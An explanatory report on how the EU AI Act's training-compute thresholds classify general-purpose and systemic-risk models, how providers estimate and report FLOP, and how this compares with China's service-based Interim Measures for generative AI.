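# Training thresholds and release rules for AI models in the European Union and China

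## Training compute, thresholds and the two sets of rules

The European Union and China use different criteria to decide which obligations AI developers have. The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies partly on the amount of computation used to train a model. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models), and the company responsible for it has extra obligations. China's main instrument, the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, has no compute threshold. It applies to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, and it requires a security assessment and an official filing for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people.

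### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which training sets. The developer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model repeatedly predict the next token. After each batch, the developer adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Pre-training, the long first stage, uses a huge body of data and gives the model its general abilities. In post-training, the developer uses narrower material, such as example answers or people's ratings of the model's output, to train the model to follow instructions or solve problems in steps. After training, the finished model computes answers to users' requests, which is called inference.

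A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. (FLOP in the AI Act is a count, while "FLOPS" on a chip's data sheet is a speed, in operations per second.) Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Doubling the size of the model doubles the compute, and doubling the data as well quadruples it. A regulator can therefore set a single limit on compute instead of separate limits on model size and data.

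Each step up in the exponent is a factor of ten, so 10^25 is a hundred times 10^23. A chip running continuously at 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to perform 10^25 operations, and ten thousand such chips would take just under twelve days. The Commission considers 10^23 FLOP typical for training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, puts the pre-training of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

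They also estimate that fine-tuning on example answers, a standard form of post-training, added only about 1 per cent to Llama's total. That 1 per cent, some 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, is still more than the entire training compute of a typical one-billion-parameter model. Other developers use a larger share of their compute for post-training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used roughly 20 per cent for its R1 reasoning model. Reasoning models also compute for longer at inference, working through a problem before they answer, which can improve their results without adding to their training compute.

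### What a threshold does

A training compute threshold gives regulators a rough way to identify potentially dangerous models before they are finished. It sorts models by a figure that the developer can work out in advance with almost no effort, and this determines who owes which duties. Regulators could in principle test every model instead, but they would have to wait until each one was finished. Even then, according to *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after its release.

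The EU has two training-compute thresholds. The Commission uses the lower one, 10^23 FLOP, as a rule of thumb for identifying general-purpose AI models, which the Act describes as models that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many products. The provider, the organisation legally responsible for the model, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

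Any compute threshold will misclassify some models. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech. The model generates text and is well over the lower threshold, but the Commission does not treat it as general-purpose because it can do only one thing. A model above the upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP is legally presumed to belong in the stricter tier unless its provider shows otherwise, and the Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the stricter tier. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best as a coarse filter of this kind. They would use one to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and they advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability over the years.

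### Why count operations?

Erben and colleagues give four reasons for choosing training compute over other measures: it correlates with capability, developers know it before release, outsiders can check it, and it correlates with cost.

The link between training compute and capability rests on scaling laws, regularities that researchers have found by training many models of different sizes. In the simplest form, loss ≈ a × C^(−b), where loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, so a developer can forecast the loss of a large run from a series of small ones. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models from the research group Epoch AI, in which larger runs reach a lower loss.

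But loss is only loosely related to the capabilities that worry regulators. The same study finds that compute only weakly predicts average performance across many tasks and is unreliable for any single task. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, models once needed around 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent. Specialised fine-tuning has since raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent of the original training compute. A FLOP count is therefore decent evidence that a model is among the most advanced, but it is a poor guide to whether the model has a particular dangerous capability.

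A stronger argument for compute thresholds is that developers can estimate compute well before training begins, because they have to reserve the chips and money for a run of this size first. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate their total before the large pre-training run. A provider who foresees crossing 10^25 FLOP may have to notify the Commission while the model is still in training, when no capability test can give a result.

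Outsiders could in theory check compute use, because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's code or data. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new legal powers or international agreements, so this advantage of compute is largely potential for now.

The European Commission estimates in its published questions and answers on the Act that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions, which keeps most universities and small firms well below it. With current training methods, a developer who reduces a run's compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model.

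Two trends make a fixed compute threshold less effective over time. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, or about a hundredfold every three years, so the threshold covers more and more models. Better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so models below the threshold become more capable.

### Run, model and service

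A legal rule can apply to a training run, a model or a service. If a company spends three months training a language model, the training run is that three-month process, and the model is essentially the file of parameters it produces. The company might then use the model to build a chatbot with a website, user accounts and content filters, which is a service. Many services can use the same model, and some models never reach the public.

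The EU applies its compute threshold to the training run, but its duties concern the resulting model. Under *Recital 97*, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, a model becomes an "AI system" only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface, and the duties for general-purpose models start when the provider places the model on the market. The early notification is an exception to this timing. The Commission treats everything from the start of the large pre-training run onwards, including later updates by the same provider, as one model with one lifecycle.

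Article 2 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) applies the rules to services that use generative AI to provide content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The measures regulate training only through service providers, whom Article 7 requires to use lawfully sourced data and base models and to take effective steps to improve the quality of the training data.

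Within that scope, Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. "Capacity" here refers to a service's influence on society, not to a model's capabilities or benchmark scores. The phrase comes from Chinese internet regulation and is older than ChatGPT. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives the text of rules from that year that apply it to forums, blogs, chat groups, short video and live streaming, and to any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or could incite people to particular actions.

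China sets numerical limits for training data and model outputs. A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), requires providers to reject a data source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful, and requires at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers to be free of listed risks. Neither limit depends on how much compute was used to train the model.

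The two schemes can treat the same model very differently. A company that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and uses it only internally has no duties under the Interim Measures. In the EU, the same model may count as placed on the market, because the Commission includes use in internal processes that are essential to a product or service the company supplies to others. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP is probably too small to be a general-purpose AI model in the EU, but if it runs a popular public chatbot in China, the Interim Measures apply to that chatbot as they would to one with a much larger model.

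### How the two regimes took shape

The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The duties in that chapter began a year before anyone could enforce them. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes that year as an adaptation period for providers. Since it ended, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the period ended, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An amending law of 2026, the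 Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

China moved faster. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, went from a public draft to final rules in about three months and narrowed the rules along the way. According to Zou and Zhang (2025) in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, comments on the draft led the CAC to limit the rules to public-facing services. The draft had also required a security assessment from every provider before a public launch; the final text requires one only for services that meet the public-opinion test, as the Library of Congress explains in *China* (2023). The Library of Congress gives the date of issue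 as 10 July, while Zou and Zhang give 13 July.

The Measures have lasted, although they are called interim. By 31 October 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 services under them, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that call a model already on file. Both figures come from a notice by the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

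| Date | Regime | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2023 | China | CAC publishes the draft Measures | Zou and Zhang |
| July 2023 | China | CAC and six other bodies issue the Interim Measures | Library of Congress |
| 15 August 2023 | China | Interim Measures take effect | Chinese central government |
| 12 July 2024 | EU | AI Act appears in the Official Journal | European Parliament |
| 1 August 2024 | EU | AI Act enters into force | Xinhua |
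| 25 April 2025 | China | Regulators issue the national standard | Standardization Administration of China |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties for general-purpose models begin | European Parliament |
| 1 November 2025 | China | National standard takes effect | Standardization Administration of China |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Enforcement of the model duties begins | Gao |

China's next step also concerns services. In July 2026 the CAC released for comment a revision of its general rules for internet information services, which adds a section on services that use AI. According to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), the revision's subjects include the labelling of AI-generated content, limits on recommendation algorithms and the handling of major AI safety risks.

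## The EU's two compute thresholds and how a model is classified

The EU's two compute thresholds have different legal force. The 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models comes from guidelines that do not bind providers. The 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic-risk models is in the Act. A provider whose model crosses it must notify the Commission, and must carry out the stricter duties unless the Commission accepts that the model is an exception.

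### The 10^23 line for general-purpose models

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of tasks, regardless of how the provider puts it on the market. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before market release.

A developer cannot apply this definition as it stands, because it does not specify how many tasks make a wide range or how well the model has to perform them. The European Commission decided that models and their uses vary too much for a precise list of capabilities. It also wanted conditions that are simple to check, because many companies have to classify their own models. Its guidelines therefore set an indicative criterion, which a model meets if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn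 text into images or video. Computer code counts as text.

The Commission justifies the second part by saying that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. The case for including image and video generators is weaker. The Commission accepts that their abilities are usually narrower, but considers their output flexible enough for many different tasks.

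The criterion is only indicative. In exceptional cases, a model that meets it lacks generality and so is not a general-purpose model, or a model that does not meet it is general enough to count as one. The guidelines illustrate the first case with several specialised models, each with a training compute of 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. Each falls outside the definition if it can do only its own narrow task.

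| The model's only task | Does it meet the criterion? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | Yes | It generates text |
| Reading text aloud | Yes | It generates speech |
| Increasing the resolution of images | Yes | It generates images |
| Filling in damaged or missing parts of images | Yes | It generates images |
| Composing music from prompts that include lyrics | Yes | Sung lyrics count as speech |
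| Producing sound effects | Yes | It can generate speech, though of low quality |
| Playing chess or video games | No | It generates no language, and no images or video from text |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | No | It generates no language, and no images or video from text |

The two image-editing examples don't clearly meet the criterion, which covers models that make images from text. A model that sharpens a photograph, for instance, starts from an image. Such a model is too narrow to be general-purpose whether or not it meets the criterion.

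The guidelines give no example of the opposite exception, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP that is still general. Their one example below the threshold is a text model trained with 10^22 FLOP that cannot perform a wide range of tasks, so it fails both the compute test and the generality test. The missing case will matter more as better algorithms and data make small models more capable.

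The Commission first proposed a lower threshold in a public consultation that ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025. At that stage there was only a "Preliminary Approach", not a full draft of the guidelines, according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird.

The European Commission explains the increase in a footnote to the final text. Its reference list for the consultation included several models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission decided that these models did not represent those the Act should cover, because non-commercial groups, such as academic teams and research non-profits, had trained them purely for research.

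This explanation concerns who trains small models, which doesn't determine what the models can do or how general they are. Recital 98 of the Act's preamble says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. A billion-parameter model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP could arguably fit that description and still not meet the Commission's criterion. The higher threshold is easier to defend as a way to spare small developers the work of classification than as a finding about where generality begins.

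The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. It says it may change its approach as technology and the market evolve, and may take benchmarks into account in future. It can also move this threshold by revising its guidelines, without new legislation.

### The presumption above 10^25

The Act reserves its stricter tier for models with high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the companies that build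 on the model.

Article 51 of the AI Act places a model in this tier if appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also place a model there, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

For the first of these routes, training compute can substitute for testing. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when the cumulative compute used for its training is greater than 10^25 FLOP. Those capabilities put the model in the stricter tier, which brings additional duties. The Commission does not have to test the model. If the provider thinks that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite exceeding the threshold, the provider has to produce the evidence.

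The threshold is a fixed number, but the European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change over time. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example if algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a full legislative procedure. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can veto a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

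### Where the figure came from

Article 51 gives the figure of 10^25 without explaining how it was derived. It dates from the last stage of the negotiations, at the end of 2023, when the parties disagreed about whether the Act should regulate general-purpose models.

The Council agreed its position in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. That position covered general-purpose AI systems but left the Commission to decide later which requirements would apply to them. In June 2023 the Parliament went further, seeking binding duties for providers of all foundation models (then the usual term for general-purpose models), whatever their size. In October Spain, which held the Council's presidency, proposed a tiered compromise in which only providers of the most capable models would have the heaviest duties. This required a test for which models belonged in the top tier.

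In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models themselves and called for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a prominent young developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and critics accused the two governments of protecting them. The Commission then tried to keep the tiers by proposing a text that relied more on codes of practice. In the political agreement of December 2023, the Parliament won binding duties for all general-purpose models. The governments that had resisted won lighter duties for most of those models and a role for codes of practice in showing compliance.

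When the Commission presented the agreement, it said that the 10^25 threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. Weeks earlier, a US executive order (since revoked) had set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, above the known models of the day. The lower European figure brought existing models into the stricter tier from the start. It is less clear who chose 10^25. The Commission's explanation suggests that the negotiators set the threshold just below the leading models of 2023, rather than basing it on a level of compute at which models become dangerous.

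### Notification within two weeks

Under Article 52(1), the provider must notify the European Commission "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The two weeks will usually start from the second of these, because the Commission expects an estimate before the large pre-training run begins. Suppose a company completes an estimate of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March and plans to train for four months. It has to notify the Commission by 15 March, before there is a finished model to test.

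The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. Providers send it through EU SEND, the European Commission's platform for confidential documents, according to the Commission's summary web page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP does not have to notify, but it should track its actual and expected compute during training and after release. Later training by the same provider counts towards the total. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it and then trains it with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the total passes the threshold and the company has to notify. A company that modifies another provider's systemic-risk model heavily enough may also have to notify.

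A provider gains little legally by failing to notify the Commission, which can place the model in the stricter tier itself and fine the provider. The stricter duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification, not from the date of the Commission's decision. This assumes that the Commission finds out, but much of what it knows about training compute comes from the developer's own figures.

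Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027.

### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in its notification that its model, because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks even though it meets the threshold. Article 52(2) requires these arguments to be "sufficiently substantiated". The word "exceptionally" in the same provision indicates that the legislators expected few such cases.

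The most promising argument is that the model does not have high-impact capabilities. Since the Act ties systemic risk to those capabilities, a model without them falls outside the stricter tier. The European Commission wants to see the model's actual or expected capabilities, including benchmark results or forecasts based on smaller training runs. It also strongly advises providers to describe the following:

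- the model's architecture, number of parameters, and inputs and outputs
- the number of training examples and the methods used to select and process the data
- the training techniques
- the tools the model is likely to use and the amount of text it can handle at once.

The Commission then asks whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which is a demanding standard. It compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers benchmark scores, other evidence of capability, and how far the training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider therefore has a much better chance of rebutting the presumption for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with mediocre scores than for one at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Rebutting it should also become easier for models just above the threshold as the leading developers move further ahead.

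However, providers have to submit their arguments with the notification, which may be due before training starts. If so, they can offer only forecasts, and a model's loss can be predicted from compute much better than its performance on particular tasks. A company may therefore have little evidence that would satisfy the Commission, even if it sincerely expects the model to be unremarkable.

A provider cannot exempt one of the most advanced models from classification by arguing that filters, refusal training or restricted access remove the danger. The Commission considers that the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The provider can count the same safeguards towards its duty to reduce those risks. This position is sensible because the tier is meant to identify models whose safeguards need supervision. If safeguards were enough to take a model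 out of the tier, the provider would no longer owe the Commission the assessments that show whether they work.

The stricter duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The Commission must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

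If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider, so even a provider that expects to win has to plan for compliance until then.

A provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind an exemption change substantially, or if the information it was based on turns out to have been seriously incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. For example, if a provider forecasts modest benchmark scores and the finished model does far better, the exemption no longer has a sound basis. The Commission can also later designate an exempted model as a systemic-risk model based on its capabilities or impact.

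### The status of the guidelines and the 2026 amendment

Most of this procedural detail comes from the Commission's guidelines, which two law firms date differently. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) gives an adoption date of 18 July 2025, while Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Commission issued them on 28 April 2026.

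The official documents indicate that the content dates from July 2025. The text is dated 18 July 2025 and is an annex to a communication in which the Commission approved "the content of the draft". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the web page that offers the document for download, also gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date.

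The date of 28 April 2026 is unconfirmed. It could be the date of formal adoption, since the word "draft" is consistent with a later formal step and the Commission sometimes approves a text in one language, then formally adopts it once the translations are ready. But neither of the Commission's two web pages on the guidelines mentions the date, and the same Mayer Brown update puts the publication in July 2026, a year too late.

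There is no sign that the text changed. The download page lists no revised version, and the guidelines that Mayer Brown summarises have the same 10^23 threshold and compliance dates as the July 2025 guidelines.

The date makes little practical difference, because the guidelines do not bind providers in either case. They explain how the European Commission reads the Act and intends to enforce it, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could argue to the Court that a model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP is too narrow to be general-purpose, and the Court would apply Article 3(63), not the Commission's criterion. The 10^25 FLOP presumption, by contrast, is part of the Act, so a provider has to rebut it with evidence about the model.

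The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act but left this part almost unchanged. The law, officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has applied since 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown. It does not change Articles 51 to 55 or the definitions of general-purpose AI models, high-impact capabilities or systemic risk. The 10^25 threshold, the two-week deadline and the provider's right to contest a classification therefore remain as adopted in 2024.

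The amending law replaces only one paragraph in Articles 51 to 56, Article 56(6) on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code through an implementing act, a formal measure for applying EU law uniformly. It must instead assess whether a code adequately covers the duties for general-purpose and systemic-risk models, and publish the result. The European Parliament and Council say formal approval was unnecessary because the codes have limited legal effect, since following one does not create a presumption that the provider complies with the Act. To show how they meet their duties, providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

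## How training compute is counted and checked

Whether a model meets either EU threshold depends on its training compute, which the provider estimates. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes two methods, one based on the model's design and the amount of training data, and the other on the chips used and how long they ran. A provider can use either, or a method of its own, as long as it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent and documents its assumptions.

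### Counting from the model's design

For a large language model, the first method comes down to one formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses to process each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes during training. Repeated text counts each time the model processes it. One model in the Commission's annex processed the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

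Erben and colleagues explain the factor of 6 by splitting each training step into two passes. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction by multiplying each parameter by an input value and adding the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. In the backward pass, the training software works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and therefore how to adjust it. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, or four more operations per parameter for each token.

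Meta trained the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the threshold for systemic-risk models. The formula leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in a passage. This computation grows with the length of the passage. Meta used passages of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and passages of 131,000 tokens for about 5 per cent of it. A detailed calculation that includes the missing computation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the short formula is only about 6 per cent too low. The error would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long passages.

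N covers only active parameters, because some models use a small part of themselves at a time. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through a few of them. DeepSeek built its V3 model this way. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

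V3 is therefore at a third of the threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold, but most of those operations never took place. The Commission's version of the formula does use the total number of parameters, but only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other designs, its general rule is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which also leaves out the parameters that a pass doesn't use.

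A small model can take more compute to train than a larger one if its developer uses enough data. In the annex, a model with 3.8 billion parameters has a training compute of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the lower EU threshold of 10^23. Another model has only 600 million parameters but a training compute of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, above the threshold, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

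### Counting from the chips

The second method multiplies four quantities:

C = n × t × p × u

Here n is the number of chips, t is how long they ran, in seconds, p is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and u is utilisation, the fraction of that peak speed the chips reached. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period and adds the results.

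Utilisation is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At an assumed 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That fits the two to four months that such runs usually take.

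An outsider who has to guess the utilisation can easily place a model near a threshold on the wrong side of it. The European Commission gives the example of an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 chip-hours of training. With a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, the total is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the lower threshold. At 40 per cent it would be 8.6 × 10^22, just under. The developer can avoid this problem by measuring its own utilisation.

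The peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. A chip typically works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a provider that uses the wrong speed from the data sheet can get a compute estimate that is off by a factor of two. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. This seems reasonable, since Erben and colleagues report that higher precision improves a model only marginally when the number of operations is the same.

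The chip-based method works for any training technique, and the provider does not have to analyse the technique to use it. But the method cannot distinguish between processes running on the same chip, which is a drawback when the rules exclude some of the work. It also misses work done on someone else's hardware, for example when a developer pays to generate training data with another company's model.

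### How closely the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. In earlier work they cite, the estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some inputs.

Neither worked example would cross the threshold if its estimate were off by a factor of two. Half of Llama's estimate is 1.9 × 10^25, still above the threshold, and double DeepSeek-V3's is 6.6 × 10^24, still below it. But for a model near the threshold, the two methods might give 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would require providers to report both figures and would classify the model by their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is 1.01 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The Commission requires only one estimate, so a provider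 can report the lower one if it sincerely trusts it.

### What goes into the total

For the 10^25 threshold, providers have to estimate cumulative training compute. Under Recital 111 of the Act, this covers activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions that it may change as technology develops. For models outside the stricter tier, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

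| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training models whose parameters the developer merges into the final model | Yes |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
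| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 for training, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out synthetic data that other developers could reuse. They compare such data to human writing, which adds nothing to the count, and point out that an auditor may be unable to tell which model produced the data. The Commission had little room to follow this advice because Recital 111 names synthetic data. It compromised by exempting public data. As a result, if two companies use the same compute to generate the same data, only the one that publishes the data can leave that compute out.

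In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger parent model. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on the parent and 2 × 10^24 on the smaller model. The smaller model's total is 2 × 10^24 plus any compute the parent used to generate private training data. That total excludes the 5 × 10^25 spent on the parent, although the smaller model gets much of its ability from the parent. This is probably the most important gap in the count. The parent itself still counts as above the threshold if the company puts it on the market.

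A developer that merges two models by averaging their parameters has to report the training compute of both. Two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each therefore count as 1.2 × 10^25 and cross the threshold, although the merged model is unlikely to match one trained from the start with that much compute. Erben and colleagues would at least count the compute of a shared base model only once. Merging two variants of the same 8 × 10^24 FLOP base model, each with 5 × 10^23 of extra training, would then give a total of 9 × 10^24 instead of 1.7 × 10^25. The Commission's annex does not address shared base models.

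The annex has no entry for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that score well. The compute for these adjustments clearly counts. The compute for generating the attempts should count too, because the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities and are in effect private synthetic data. The compute for training a separate model to score the attempts is exempt. The annex has no specific rule on the compute for running that model, but providers should probably count it under the general rule.

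The attempts can take far more compute than the adjustments. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would leave out more than 99 per cent of the work. They also estimate that post-training took about 20 per cent of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, which the company built from V3. This implies a total of roughly 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the threshold.

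Compute for failed experiments doesn't count if the developer gains only knowledge from them. The declared total can therefore be much lower than the compute the developer used to develop a model.

### When another company modifies a model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The European Commission considers such a company to be the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission uses whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute.

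The Commission chose a relative limit because the same extra training takes more compute on a larger model. Training compute (C) is approximately six times the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D), or C ≈ 6 × N × D. If a company retrains all the parameters, N stays the same, so a third of the original compute is enough to train on a third of the original number of tokens, whatever the size of the model.

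For DeepSeek-V3, a third of the original compute is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 4.9 trillion tokens of further training. A company that modifies the model using more compute than this becomes the provider of a general-purpose model, but its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification. If it added more than about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would pass 10^25 and the modified model would presumably fall into the stricter tier, because the Commission also counts the compute used to train any existing parameters that a developer builds on.

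A company that uses more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama 3.1 405B has to notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties for the modified model, because the original model is above the systemic-risk threshold.

Sometimes the company modifying a model doesn't know the original compute and cannot estimate it. The Commission then replaces the limit with a third of the relevant threshold:

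- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model.

These fallback figures can be much stricter than the normal rule. If DeepSeek had kept V3's size and training data secret, a company modifying it would have reached the limit at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 3 per cent of the 1.1 × 10^24 that applies when the details are known.

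The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the one-third criterion and expects more to do so in future. The criterion is easy to apply, but it is a weak guide to whether a model has changed significantly. If post-training was 20 per cent of R1's total compute, it took a quarter as much compute as V3's original training. Another company doing the same work would have stayed below one-third, even though the work turned a conventional language model into a reasoning model.

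### When a developer can know

A provider's duty to notify the Commission can begin as soon as it knows that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues set out what developers typically know at each stage:

| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months before training | Maximum available compute and a rough model size |
| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | Planned design and amount of data |
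| Small-scale experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested design and a more reliable estimate |
| Committing chips to the run | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and a high-confidence estimate |
| Training | Usually 2 to 6 months | Actual use so far |
| End of training | After the full run | Final compute |

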